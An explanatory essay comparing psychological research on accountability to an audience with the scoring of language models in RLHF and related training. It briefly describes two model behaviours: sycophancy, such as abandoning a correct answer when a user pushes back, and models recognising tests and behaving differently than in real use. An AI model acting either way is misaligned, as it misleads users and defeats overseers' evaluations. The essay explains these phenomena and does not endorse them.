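# Accountability to an evaluator: when it improves reasoning and when it produces conformity, in people and in AI models

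## What it means to answer to an evaluator

In psychology, accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify their judgments to someone who can approve or disapprove of them. Suppose a researcher asks a volunteer to explain her view of the death penalty to someone she knows opposes it. She knows beforehand which answer will please the listener. If the listener is instead a stranger whose opinions she doesn't know, she has to be ready for objections from any side.

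Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, put 325 people in roughly this position, with the death penalty as one of four political issues. People in such experiments sometimes move toward the listener's view, criticize their own view before anyone else can, or defend more firmly what they have already said. The effect on AI models is similarly uncertain. Developers train them by scoring their answers, which can make a model more accurate or merely more agreeable.

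### Accountability and its audience

The audience is the person or group to whom someone owes an account. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers summarize accountability as the question of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Those consequences range from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life, according to *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a study of attitudes to civilian casualties in war.

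*Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) lists four factors that can make a person feel accountable, taken from the field's standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999): someone else is watching, others can trace the action to the person who did it, the person will have to give reasons, and consequences will depend on an assessment. Most experiments include more than one of these. In the death-penalty study, accountable subjects expected to justify their opinions in a taped conversation with a partner who would have their answers in hand. Unaccountable subjects identified themselves only by a five-digit number of their own choosing, and the experimenters told them that researchers at another institution would analyze what they wrote. If the two groups' responses differ, the design cannot show which factor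 caused the difference. The stakes were also low, since the worst that could happen was an awkward talk with a fellow subject.

Accountability doesn't require an actual evaluation. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) treats it as a state of mind, in which a person believes that an audience may evaluate her and that rewards or sanctions depend on the result. Experimenters therefore often check whether their instructions produced this belief. In one condition of *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, 83.7% of participants expected to have to explain their judgments to an experimenter, 7.0% did not, and the rest were unsure. When Tetlock and colleagues asked their subjects how they felt, the accountable ones reported being more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and also having more fun.

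The effect of accountability also depends on whether people learn of it before or after they decide. Hall and colleagues list this among the main conditions that alter what accountability does, along with whether the audience's preferences are known. People who learn of it only afterwards already have a position to defend, which makes it harder for them to change their minds. The death-penalty study varied something similar to this. All its accountable subjects heard about the coming conversation before they stated any opinion, but half wrote out their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and half did so after. The groups therefore differed in whether they had already committed themselves to an opinion when they wrote down their thoughts.

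### Three things a study can measure

An experiment on accountability can measure the opinion a person states, the complexity of her thinking, or the accuracy of her judgment. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another, and this causes much confusion.

Stated opinion is the simplest measure. Tetlock and colleagues had subjects rate each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. Attitude shifting is movement on these scales toward the audience's known view. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a person has changed her mind or is only giving a different answer.

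To measure complexity, subjects in the same experiment had five minutes per issue to write down their thoughts, and trained scorers rated the writing from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity". The score depends on differentiation, which is the number of distinct considerations a person takes into account, and integration, which is how much she connects them. One subject scored 1 for calling capital punishment barbaric, citing the commandment against killing and failing to see why anyone found the matter difficult. Another scored 3 for feeling that some crimes call for the death penalty but worrying about executing an innocent person, without connecting the two thoughts. A third scored 5 for comparing how victims and criminals see the issue and then supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is beyond doubt. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can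 get the same score, high or low, because the scorers do not rate the opinion itself.

Scorers using this measure read what people wrote, which may not be everything they thought. The group averages in the experiment also all fell between about 1.3 and 2.1, so "more complex thinking" here meant a move from one consideration toward two, far short of a worked-out synthesis.

An experimenter can't score the accuracy of someone's view on a question like the death penalty, because there is no outside standard to check it against. Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987) used a task that has one. Subjects saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and predicted their other answers, and the experimenters could check these predictions against the real answers. Accountable subjects thought in more complex ways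 and made more accurate predictions.

Accountability can make people's thinking more complex without improving their judgment. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Some subjects also read irrelevant details, such as that he played tennis a few times a month. Accountable subjects used more of the information but were no better at telling which of it was useful, and the irrelevant details pulled their predictions further toward the average.

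### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

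Pretraining produces a "base model", which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. The model will then answer that the capital is Paris.

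Up to this point the model has imitated text. In preference training, developers begin to score what it writes. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters see a prompt with two or more answers from the model and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the usual one, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a modest number of prompts yields many judgments. Lambert puts the number of prompts at this stage at 33,000.

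Even so, raters cannot read everything that a model will write in training. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and the usual way of linking these numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In this model the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

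P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores two points higher, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.

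Next, in reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case). Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimizing for its scores without restraint can make the language model's answers worse. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and other AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make.

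Some tasks can be scored without anyone's preference. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it passes its tests, and the result becomes the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used it on about 10,000 prompts at the end of training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a far larger scale for its reasoning model R1. R1's last stage combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. "Evaluator" here means whatever does the scoring, whether a human rater, a reward model or an automatic checker. The evaluator has the same role in training as the audience has in the human experiments.

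### Sycophancy, process and outcome

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) argues that a response is sycophantic only if the user has signaled a belief, preference or self-image, the model has moved toward it, and the response is less well grounded as a result. A model that drops a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?" meets all three conditions. Changing an answer because the user has produced better evidence is not sycophantic, and neither is simply being kind. People can be sycophantic too. Tetlock and Mellers write of "sycophantic attitude shifting" among intelligence analysts who support the flawed views of politicians.

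Evaluators also differ in what they judge. Under process accountability, people answer only for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, only for the result. An intelligence agency might judge an analyst on how carefully she weighed her sources or on whether her forecast came true.

Model training has a similar distinction. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit. Process supervision scores individual reasoning steps, often with a process reward model that typically labels each one correct, neutral or incorrect.

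### Expecting a judgment and being shaped by judgments

A person in an experiment and a model in training are in different situations, though the shared vocabulary can obscure this. The volunteer with the death-penalty question hears that a conversation is coming and adjusts what she writes within the hour. Her behavior changes because of what she expects, before anyone has approved or disapproved of anything. The experiment does not show whether any of the change lasts after she goes home.

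During training, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights based on that score. Each score changes the weights very little, but the changes accumulate over thousands of prompts. This process works whether or not the model represents the fact that something is judging it. After training, people use the model with those weights, a phase engineers call inference. Earlier scores therefore still influence its replies, even though a user's question normally triggers no scoring or adjustment. Developers do collect users' reactions after release, but those reactions change the weights only if the developers train the model again.

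Another difference is that the volunteer softens her opinion for the person who will judge it, while a model that flatters a user is usually flattering someone who had no part in scoring the model.

People and models can both be shaped by past evaluation and adjust to evaluation they expect. People come to the laboratory with habits formed by years of approval and disapproval. Tetlock and colleagues assigned subjects to conditions at random, which spreads these habits evenly across the groups, so the groups differ in the evaluation they expect. Models can also respond to signs of evaluation in a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently because a prompt looks like a test is adjusting on the spot, much as the volunteer does, without any change to its weights.

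## How a known audience, an unknown audience and a prior commitment change thinking

By the mid-1980s, psychologists had evidence that accountability can affect people in at least three ways, by making them conform, think harder or persist with a failing policy. Negotiators who expected to justify a bargain to the people they represented had more trouble compromising, most likely because their constituents favored toughness and they didn't want to look weak. In other experiments, people who expected to justify a judgment paid attention to more of the evidence and revised their first impressions more readily. Fox and Staw (1979) found that decision makers with a failing policy were most likely to commit more resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board of directors. Tetlock and colleagues, who review this work, concede that it looks inconsistent on the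 surface.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected in *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice* (1985) that laboratory research on judgment had cut people off from the organizations and relationships in which they normally make decisions. He suggested thinking of the decision maker as a politician, because everyone has to answer to somebody and people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed, as was common in psychology at the time, that people avoid mental work where they can. His social contingency model predicts how a person will respond based on whether she knows what her audience thinks and whether she has already committed herself to a position.

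If someone knows the audience's views and hasn't yet taken a position, the easiest way for her to win approval is to say what the audience already believes. Tetlock calls this mental shortcut the acceptability heuristic. It saves her from weighing arguments and results in attitude shifting, where she moves her stated views toward the audience's.

Someone who doesn't know the audience's views can't take the shortcut of agreeing with them. She has to imagine what a critic might say and prepare for it, which is called pre-emptive self-criticism. Under this model, she deserves little moral credit for thinking hard, because she would presumably have taken the shortcut if she could.

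Someone who has already taken a position would look weak or insincere if she changed her mind, and not much better if she publicly expressed doubt. She therefore spends most of her effort finding reasons why she was right. This is called defensive bolstering. It may take as much thought as self-criticism, so we can't tell the two apart by how hard someone is thinking.

People can combine these responses. Someone facing a stranger might guess the stranger's views, shift toward that guess and still prepare for objections. Someone facing a known audience might be persuaded by its view while preparing to talk to it, in which case calling the change "conformity" is slightly unfair.

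The 1985 chapter drew on Tetlock's earlier experiments. In a 1983 experiment, people who expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative shifted toward that person's position, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know their listener's views kept their own positions and thought in more complex ways. Tetlock saw a possible application in "multiple advocacy", Alexander George's proposal that advisers from different parts of an organization should debate policy in a structured, balanced way. George considered it crucial that the advisers not know what the leader thinks.

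### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues then tested all three predictions in a single experiment, the one with the death-penalty question. It had eight groups of about 40 people. The other issues were affirmative action quotas, a nuclear freeze (the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons) and tuition at the University of California, which then charged students only fees.

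Two of the eight groups expected no conversation. Two expected to justify their opinions to another subject whose views they didn't know. Two heard that their partner had given liberal answers in an earlier session, supporting affirmative action and the freeze and opposing capital punishment and tuition. The last two heard that their partner held the opposite view on all four policies. Within each pair, one group wrote down its thoughts before rating the policies and the other did so afterwards.

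The researchers promised everyone, including the accountable subjects, that their written thoughts would be confidential and untraceable. Only the ratings would go to the partner. The thoughts were therefore a fairly private measure and the ratings a public one, although it's hard to know how much people trusted the promise when they were about to discuss the same issues on tape.

Two scorers rated the thoughts for integrative complexity and agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Where they differed, the researchers used the score from the one who didn't know the hypotheses. Nobody scored 7, which requires an awareness of complex trade-offs between values. The table gives each group's average complexity score and its average opinion on a 7-point scale, where higher numbers are more liberal.

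| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinions first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among subjects who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown audience wrote the most complex ones. Their complexity scores averaged 2.05, about half a point higher than those of unaccountable subjects and reliably higher than those of subjects with liberal or conservative partners. An average would rise by half a point if a quarter of the answers went from 1 to 3 and the rest stayed the same. The pattern held on three of the four issues. On the fourth, tuition, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

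These subjects, who didn't know what their partner thought, moved very little toward the middle of the scale. Their average opinion was 4.68, against 4.80 for the unaccountable subjects, and the middle of the scale is 4. Tetlock and colleagues had worried that they might choose the middle as another way to save effort, since it is never very far from anyone's opinion.

The same unknown audience had the opposite effect on people who had already given their opinions. Their complexity averaged 1.39, below the 1.64 of unaccountable subjects who had also given opinions first. Subjects with an unknown audience who had not given opinions first averaged 2.05. Both groups with an unknown audience had heard the same announcement at the start, and differed only in whether they had marked a few scales before they began to write.

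Complexity also fell among opinions-first subjects who knew their partner's views, to 1.32 with a liberal partner and to 1.47 with a conservative one, though the second drop was only borderline significant. The thoughts they listed are consistent with bolstering. Most subjects held liberal opinions, and those who stated their opinions first listed more liberal thoughts per issue (2.16) than those who listed their thoughts first (1.72). The number of liberal thoughts also correlated more strongly with the liberalism of the opinion when opinions came first (0.74) than when thoughts did (0.60).

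Marking an opinion simplified people's thinking only if they also expected to defend it. Tetlock and colleagues had expected that marking it would be enough, because cognitive dissonance theory says people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs. But unaccountable subjects scored 1.64 for complexity after giving their opinions and 1.56 before, which is no real difference. They did list more liberal thoughts afterwards (2.26 against 1.75), so commitment may have had some effect on them.

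Subjects may have been preparing for the discussion by collecting thoughts that made their positions look sound. A person who is about to defend an opinion to a stranger has good reason to write down her best arguments, so her list will be simple and one-sided even if she knows the other side's case well. Tetlock and colleagues raise this possibility but think that dissonance may also have contributed, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

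### Why opinions moved only after people had time to think

The most surprising result concerned attitude shifting, in which people move their views toward those of a known audience. Tetlock and colleagues had considered two explanations. One was that shifting is a shortcut that takes no thought, so people should do it whether or not they have had time to reflect. The other was that it comes from preparing for the conversation. A subject who expects to meet a conservative tries to imagine how a conservative sees the issue, and the arguments she comes up with are then on her mind when she asks herself what she thinks. In that case, people should shift much more after they have had time to organize their thoughts.

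The results favored the second explanation. When thoughts came first, subjects with a liberal partner gave opinions about 0.7 points more liberal than those of unaccountable subjects, and subjects with a conservative partner were about 0.4 points more conservative. When opinions came first, subjects knew what their partner wanted to hear and had the best opportunity to say it without thinking, but their average opinions were practically the same with either partner (4.71 and 4.67).

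The written thoughts suggest how subjects' opinions shifted. Before rating anything, subjects with a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue. With a conservative partner, the averages were 1.49 and 0.93. Tetlock and colleagues then controlled for these numbers, in effect comparing the opinions of people who had listed similar thoughts. The shifts toward both audiences shrank but did not disappear, and the difference between the thoughts-first and opinions-first groups was no longer significant. They concluded that subjects had made a real effort to understand the partner's perspective and had worked some of it into their own view.

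This result fits poorly with the social contingency model's account of conformity. According to the model, people adopt a known audience's view because it is less work, but in the experiment they adopted it only after doing some work. The shift also seems to have been more than lip service, since the subjects' supposedly private notes had moved in the same direction as their public ratings.

However, controlling for thoughts can't show what caused what. A subject might have decided to agree with her partner as soon as she heard about him, then listed reasons to suit that decision. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, a review of research on persuasion and social influence, points to studies in which the statistics work equally well with thoughts explaining attitudes or attitudes explaining thoughts. Some of the shift also remained after this control, which could reflect ordinary politeness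 or thoughts that people had but didn't write down.

Better evidence comes from experiments that gave people a motive and then observed its effects. Wood describes one by Lundgren and Prislin (1998). Participants who wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner chose to read arguments for the partner's side, and their thoughts and stated opinions favored that side too. Those who wanted to be accurate chose arguments from both sides, had more balanced thoughts and ended up fairly neutral. Those who wanted to defend their own position read and thought in its favor and became more extreme. These patterns closely resemble attitude shifting, self-criticism and bolstering, respectively.

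Lundgren and Prislin also asked participants for their opinions later, in private, and found that the opinions they had given to please a partner persisted. Chen and colleagues had found the same in 1996. Wood suggests that people remember and reuse their earlier judgment, or return to the information behind it, which was one-sided. If so, thinking more does not necessarily protect against conformity. Someone who reads and reasons selectively to suit an audience may convince herself, and she will then have reasons to give when somebody challenges her.

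Older research on a similar situation is less flattering. In forewarning experiments, researchers tell people that they will soon hear an argument against their view, and ask for their opinion before they hear it. Wood and Quinn (2003) combined 20 of these experiments in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* and found that people shifted toward the coming argument by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, a modest effect. In four studies where people first listed their thoughts, the average shift was about zero (−0.02). In two where researchers distracted people so that they couldn't think, it was 0.60. In seven where researchers announced that the argument had been canceled, warned and unwarned people no longer differed reliably (0.08).

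People shift toward an audience's view without thinking, stop shifting when they think, and return to their old opinion when the pressure is off, as we'd expect if conformity were a shortcut. In an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock called such changes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move to where the audience is and snap back once it has gone. He added that people sometimes do this deliberately and sometimes without noticing.

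These findings differ partly because most people in the forewarning experiments weren't accountable. They expected to listen to a message, often from an expert, and then fill in a questionnaire. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting their self-image. A person who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing in advance. This would explain why people shifted toward the other side a good deal when the speaker was an expert (0.71) and not at all when the speaker was a peer (−0.04). Tetlock's subjects expected to talk with a peer. People also didn't shift toward the other side in the only two studies that Wood and Quinn could classify as involving a discussion or a defense of one's views (−0.14).

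That last result is a problem for both explanations, since Tetlock's subjects did shift toward a peer to whom they expected to defend themselves. But two studies are weak evidence, and the evidence on thought listing is hardly stronger. Of the four studies, one found a very large shift toward the argument (1.17), and the other three found no reliable shift. Tetlock's 1983 experiment is among those three, and Wood and Quinn's estimate for it comes from groups of 12, with a margin of error wide enough to include a shift in either direction. The 1989 experiment is much larger, with about 40 people in each group, and is probably the better guide to the narrow question of what people do when they must justify themselves to a known peer. It doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted, because Tetlock and colleagues asked for them only once.

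### A mostly liberal subject pool

The experiment was also limited by its sample, which listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that this liberal climate made people less willing to move to the right, which may be why subjects shifted less toward a conservative partner than toward a liberal one.

The group was mostly liberal, which also affects what the complexity scores mean. A conservative thought usually appeared as a qualification to a liberal line of reasoning, and qualifications raise the score. Complexity therefore correlated with the number of conservative thoughts people listed (0.34) but hardly with the number of liberal thoughts (0.07). A liberal subject who collects a few conservative arguments only to get on with a conservative partner will score higher for complexity, even though this counts as conformity under the model.

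A second measure supports this worry. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how one-sided each subject's thoughts were by dividing the number on the more common side by the total. Four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought would score 0.80, and a completely one-sided list would score 1. Among thoughts-first subjects, those with an unknown audience averaged 0.75 and those with a conservative partner averaged 0.74, while the other two groups both averaged 0.82. By this measure, preparing to meet a known conservative produced thinking about as balanced as preparing to meet someone whose views were unknown. People may think in a balanced way whenever they expect to hear from a side they don't already agree with, and an unknown audience may be only one way to bring this about.

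Among subjects with a liberal partner, those who took more conservative positions wrote more complex thoughts than those who agreed with the partner. Liberals who disagreed with a conservative partner showed no such difference. Tetlock and colleagues don't think this reflects how liberals and conservatives reason. They think it arose because conservatives were disagreeing with most of the people around them as well as with their partner, while liberals were disagreeing only with their partner. If they are right, subjects were answering to more people than the partner the experimenters had described.

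Personality made less difference than the researchers expected. Dogmatic subjects wrote somewhat simpler thoughts overall, but they were no more likely than others to bolster. Subjects with high social anxiety, who seem especially likely to conform, didn't shift more than anyone else.

### Advertising professionals and their own departments

Outside the laboratory, people nearly always answer to several audiences at once, so it is harder to tell which strategy they are using. Tetlock pointed out to Beck that a politician who moves toward the voters' view may be cowardly or responsive to the public, and one who won't move may be rigid or principled. He also said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. To improve it, accountability has to come before the decision and from an audience that people respect but whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to justify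 what they have already said or done.

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied professionals, who seldom meet these conditions. The participants worked in the account, research and creative departments of several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about advertising copy, they first judged 12 ads privately, then received research data and predicted, as a number, how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied whether they expected to be accountable for their predictions and how informative the research was. Brown then used statistical analysis to determine how much weight each person had given to the research and to their own first judgment.

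These people knew which kind of reasoning their own department respected, though they had no colleague's opinion of the ads to copy. Supervisors in account service and research tend to favor numbers and analysis, while creative departments tend to favor empathy and personal judgment. When they were accountable, account and research staff gave the research more weight, and creative staff gave it less. Brown calls this "policy bolstering", meaning that people favor their own constituency's particular way of deciding.

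This is an important extension of the social contingency model. People who don't know which answer an audience wants may still know what sort of argument will satisfy it, and they can then conform in their methods.

Brown's experiment is stronger evidence for the divergence than for its explanation. People are not assigned to creative departments at random, and those who work in one may already trust their intuition. Accountability may have made them rely more on the method they knew best, regardless of what their supervisors would have thought. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that varied the audience but kept the people the same.

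Accountability helped the professionals in one respect. When the research was uninformative, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment, so they had evidently read the data closely enough to see that it was of little use. The students who predicted grades from study hours and tennis habits had not managed this. But accountable participants were also more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. Brown warns that this kind of accountability can make it harder for people from different departments to agree, because each department relies more on its own way of judging an ad.

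## Which errors accountability reduces, leaves alone or makes worse

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. People also need to believe that the audience wants an accurate judgment, cares how they reach that judgment, is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

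The social contingency model explains why accountability must be announced early and why the audience's views must be unknown. Most of the other conditions make it harder to get away with a bad argument. A poorly informed audience won't notice what someone has left out, and an audience that only wants a particular result won't mind. Legitimacy matters because people who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop trying, as Lerner and Tetlock warn in a passage that Beck quotes.

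These conditions affect how people think, but whether more thought reduces an error depends on what caused it. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability has worked only on biases that come from neglecting relevant information or paying too little attention to one's own reasoning. A juror who stopped listening halfway through a trial can do better by making an effort. But a person who has never learned a rule of statistics won't discover it by concentrating, and someone who already gives weight to irrelevant facts may use more of them when thinking harder.

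### Errors that come from too little thought

In 1983, Tetlock asked students to act as jurors in a murder case and gave them evidence for and against the suspect's guilt in different orders. People in such tasks often give too much weight to what they read first, a bias called the primacy effect. According to Tetlock and Boettger's summary of the experiment, accountability eliminated this effect and helped the students remember more of the evidence.

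In a 1985 experiment, Tetlock found that accountable subjects were less prone to attribute people's behavior to their character when circumstances had forced it. In the standard test of this error, subjects read an essay and estimate what its writer really believes. They tend to assume that the writer believes the argument, even when they know that someone else chose the writer's side.

Tetlock and Kim's personality prediction task gave a similar result. Accountable subjects predicted more accurately and judged their own accuracy better, and the complexity of their thinking statistically accounted for both improvements. Brown's advertising professionals, by contrast, became more confident whether or not they were right, possibly because they knew what sort of reasoning their departments respected.

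In each of these experiments, subjects could have corrected the error by taking into account information they already had: the later evidence about Mr. Grey, the essay writer's instructions, or the test-taker's inconsistent answers. Tetlock and Boettger noticed that every study in which accountability had reduced bias used a task like these, where more complex thinking was likely to help. They therefore designed their experiment on study hours and grades, where they expected such thinking to do harm.

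### How irrelevant facts weaken a good prediction

The student in the experiment, Robert, studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. The average grade at Berkeley was about 3.0, and the experimenters told subjects to predict 3.0 if they felt they had no useful information. Whether or not they were accountable, subjects who knew only Robert's study hours predicted grades about 0.6 points above or below this average, or roughly 3.6 if he studied 31 hours and 2.4 if he studied 3.

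Other subjects also learned that Robert's friends thought him honest, that he described himself as cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group of students had rated each fact as useless for predicting grades, but the facts still moved subjects' predictions toward the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information.

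The effect was much larger under accountability. Unaccountable subjects who read the irrelevant facts still made predictions 0.32 points from the average, but accountable subjects were only 0.11 points away. The accountable subjects predicted about a 3.1 for a student who studied 31 hours a week, almost what the experimenters had told them to predict if they had no useful information.

The table gives the average distance of predictions from 3.0 and the complexity of subjects' written thoughts, rated on the usual 1-to-7 scale. Each figure comes from 20 people.

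| What subjects read | Distance, unaccountable | Distance, accountable | Complexity, unaccountable | Complexity, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| Hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

The written thoughts show how accountable subjects reached these predictions. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed that he was superficial. A third inferred from his tennis that he had a lot of energy, which would help him. These inferences are far-fetched, and they make Robert seem a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Subjects then no longer expect top grades from him if he is hardworking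 but also unstable and superficial, or failure if he is idle but has plenty of energy.

An older explanation of dilution fits these notes well. People often predict how someone will do by comparing him with their picture of a good or bad student. If Robert studies 3 hours a week, he closely fits the picture of a bad student. If he also plays tennis and tells the truth, he fits it less closely, because those details aren't part of the picture. Someone who carefully considers all these details will therefore see Robert as less like a typical bad student than someone who skims over them.

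Among subjects who read the irrelevant facts, those who had more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions (a correlation of −0.46). However, complexity seems to explain only part of accountability's effect. Across all the subjects who read these facts, accountability had a correlation of −0.36 with a prediction's distance from the average. When Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity, this correlation weakened by about 40%, to −0.21. The remaining correlation was not statistically significant but was still fairly substantial.

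The other rows of the table count against the explanation that accountable subjects were simply being cautious because an extreme prediction is harder to defend in an interview. Their predictions were no more moderate than other subjects' when they knew only the study hours, and were more extreme when the extra facts pointed the same way, as when a hardworking Robert also found his courses extremely interesting. Accountability therefore made people respond more strongly to nearly everything they read, which helped only when the information was relevant to the prediction.

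The same subjects also rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11 with 6 as the average. Irrelevant facts, such as the patient's skiing injury and his fondness for jokes, moved ratings closer to 6, more so when subjects were accountable. The distance from 6 fell from 2.55 to 0.45 for accountable subjects and from 2.35 to 1.45 for unaccountable subjects.

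It is less clear that subjects were being unreasonable. In conversation, people rarely mention irrelevant things, so a listener can usually assume that what she hears is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger accept that their subjects may have treated the experiment the same way. The announcement may have encouraged them, because it described the coming interview as a study of the types of information people use to form impressions. Someone who expects that interview might well think she ought to use some information. But the experimenters had told everyone that the information might not be useful. Tetlock and Boettger suspect that the effect would disappear if nobody could connect the extra facts to Robert, as with news of methane storms on Jupiter.

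The predictions also couldn't be checked against real grades, because Robert was fictional. The accountable subjects' answers were worse in the sense that facts with no bearing on grades had changed them. If study hours are a poor guide to grades, a prediction of 3.1 might have been more accurate than one of 3.6, although subjects would have reached it for bad reasons.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

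Thinking about an audience can also lead people to choose an option because it is easy to justify. One example is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it becomes the middle one. Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera with few features and a more expensive one with more. If it adds a third camera that has still more features and costs still more, the second tends to gain customers, even though the third gives them no reason to prefer the second to the first.

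Simonson (1989) found in *Choice Based on Reasons* that the compromise effect, the tendency to favor a middle option, tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. People who chose the middle option also tended to make more elaborate and difficult decisions, so they were not saving effort. The middle option is attractive to a camera buyer who expects criticism because she can tell a thrifty critic that she avoided the most expensive model and a demanding critic that she avoided the most basic.

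This argument is especially useful when she doesn't know what her critic thinks. An unknown audience, which Lerner and Tetlock list among the conditions for better thinking, may therefore make this error worse. In the death-penalty experiment, people facing an unknown audience barely moved toward the middle of the scale, but they probably already had opinions on these issues. Simonson wrote about choices where people are unsure what they prefer, and a ready justification probably matters more there.

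Accountability can worsen other errors besides persistence with a failing policy. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which it led people to avoid risk and ambiguity rather indiscriminately, or to accept bad reasoning that sounded plausible. Hall and colleagues describe an experiment in which accountable people relied more on stereotypes about age. Thinking more won't reliably correct such errors if people are just looking for an acceptable reason.

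### Accountability among professionals

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behavior and some negative ones, and warned that the findings don't always carry over to public administration. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide. Taking longer is good evidence that accountability makes people try harder, but it doesn't show much about whether they do better.

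We also can't learn from the review how often accountability fails, because Aleksovska and colleagues searched for published articles, books and conference papers, and researchers are generally less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples. Effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, which suggests that accountability would have a smaller effect in a workplace than in the typical experiment.

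Schillemans (2022) addressed this problem in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* by adapting the murder case for professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of information about a semipublic organization that had gone bankrupt, half of them incriminating its chief executive. They couldn't take notes or look back. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the chief executive had mismanaged the organization, and justified their rating from memory.

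The participants were 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. The students and regulators showed a recency effect, giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. Tetlock found the opposite in 1983, probably because his subjects had two minutes to think before they recalled the evidence and Schillemans's had none. The regulators were at least as prone to the recency effect as the students, although almost half of them remembered the facts without error, compared with 8% of the students.

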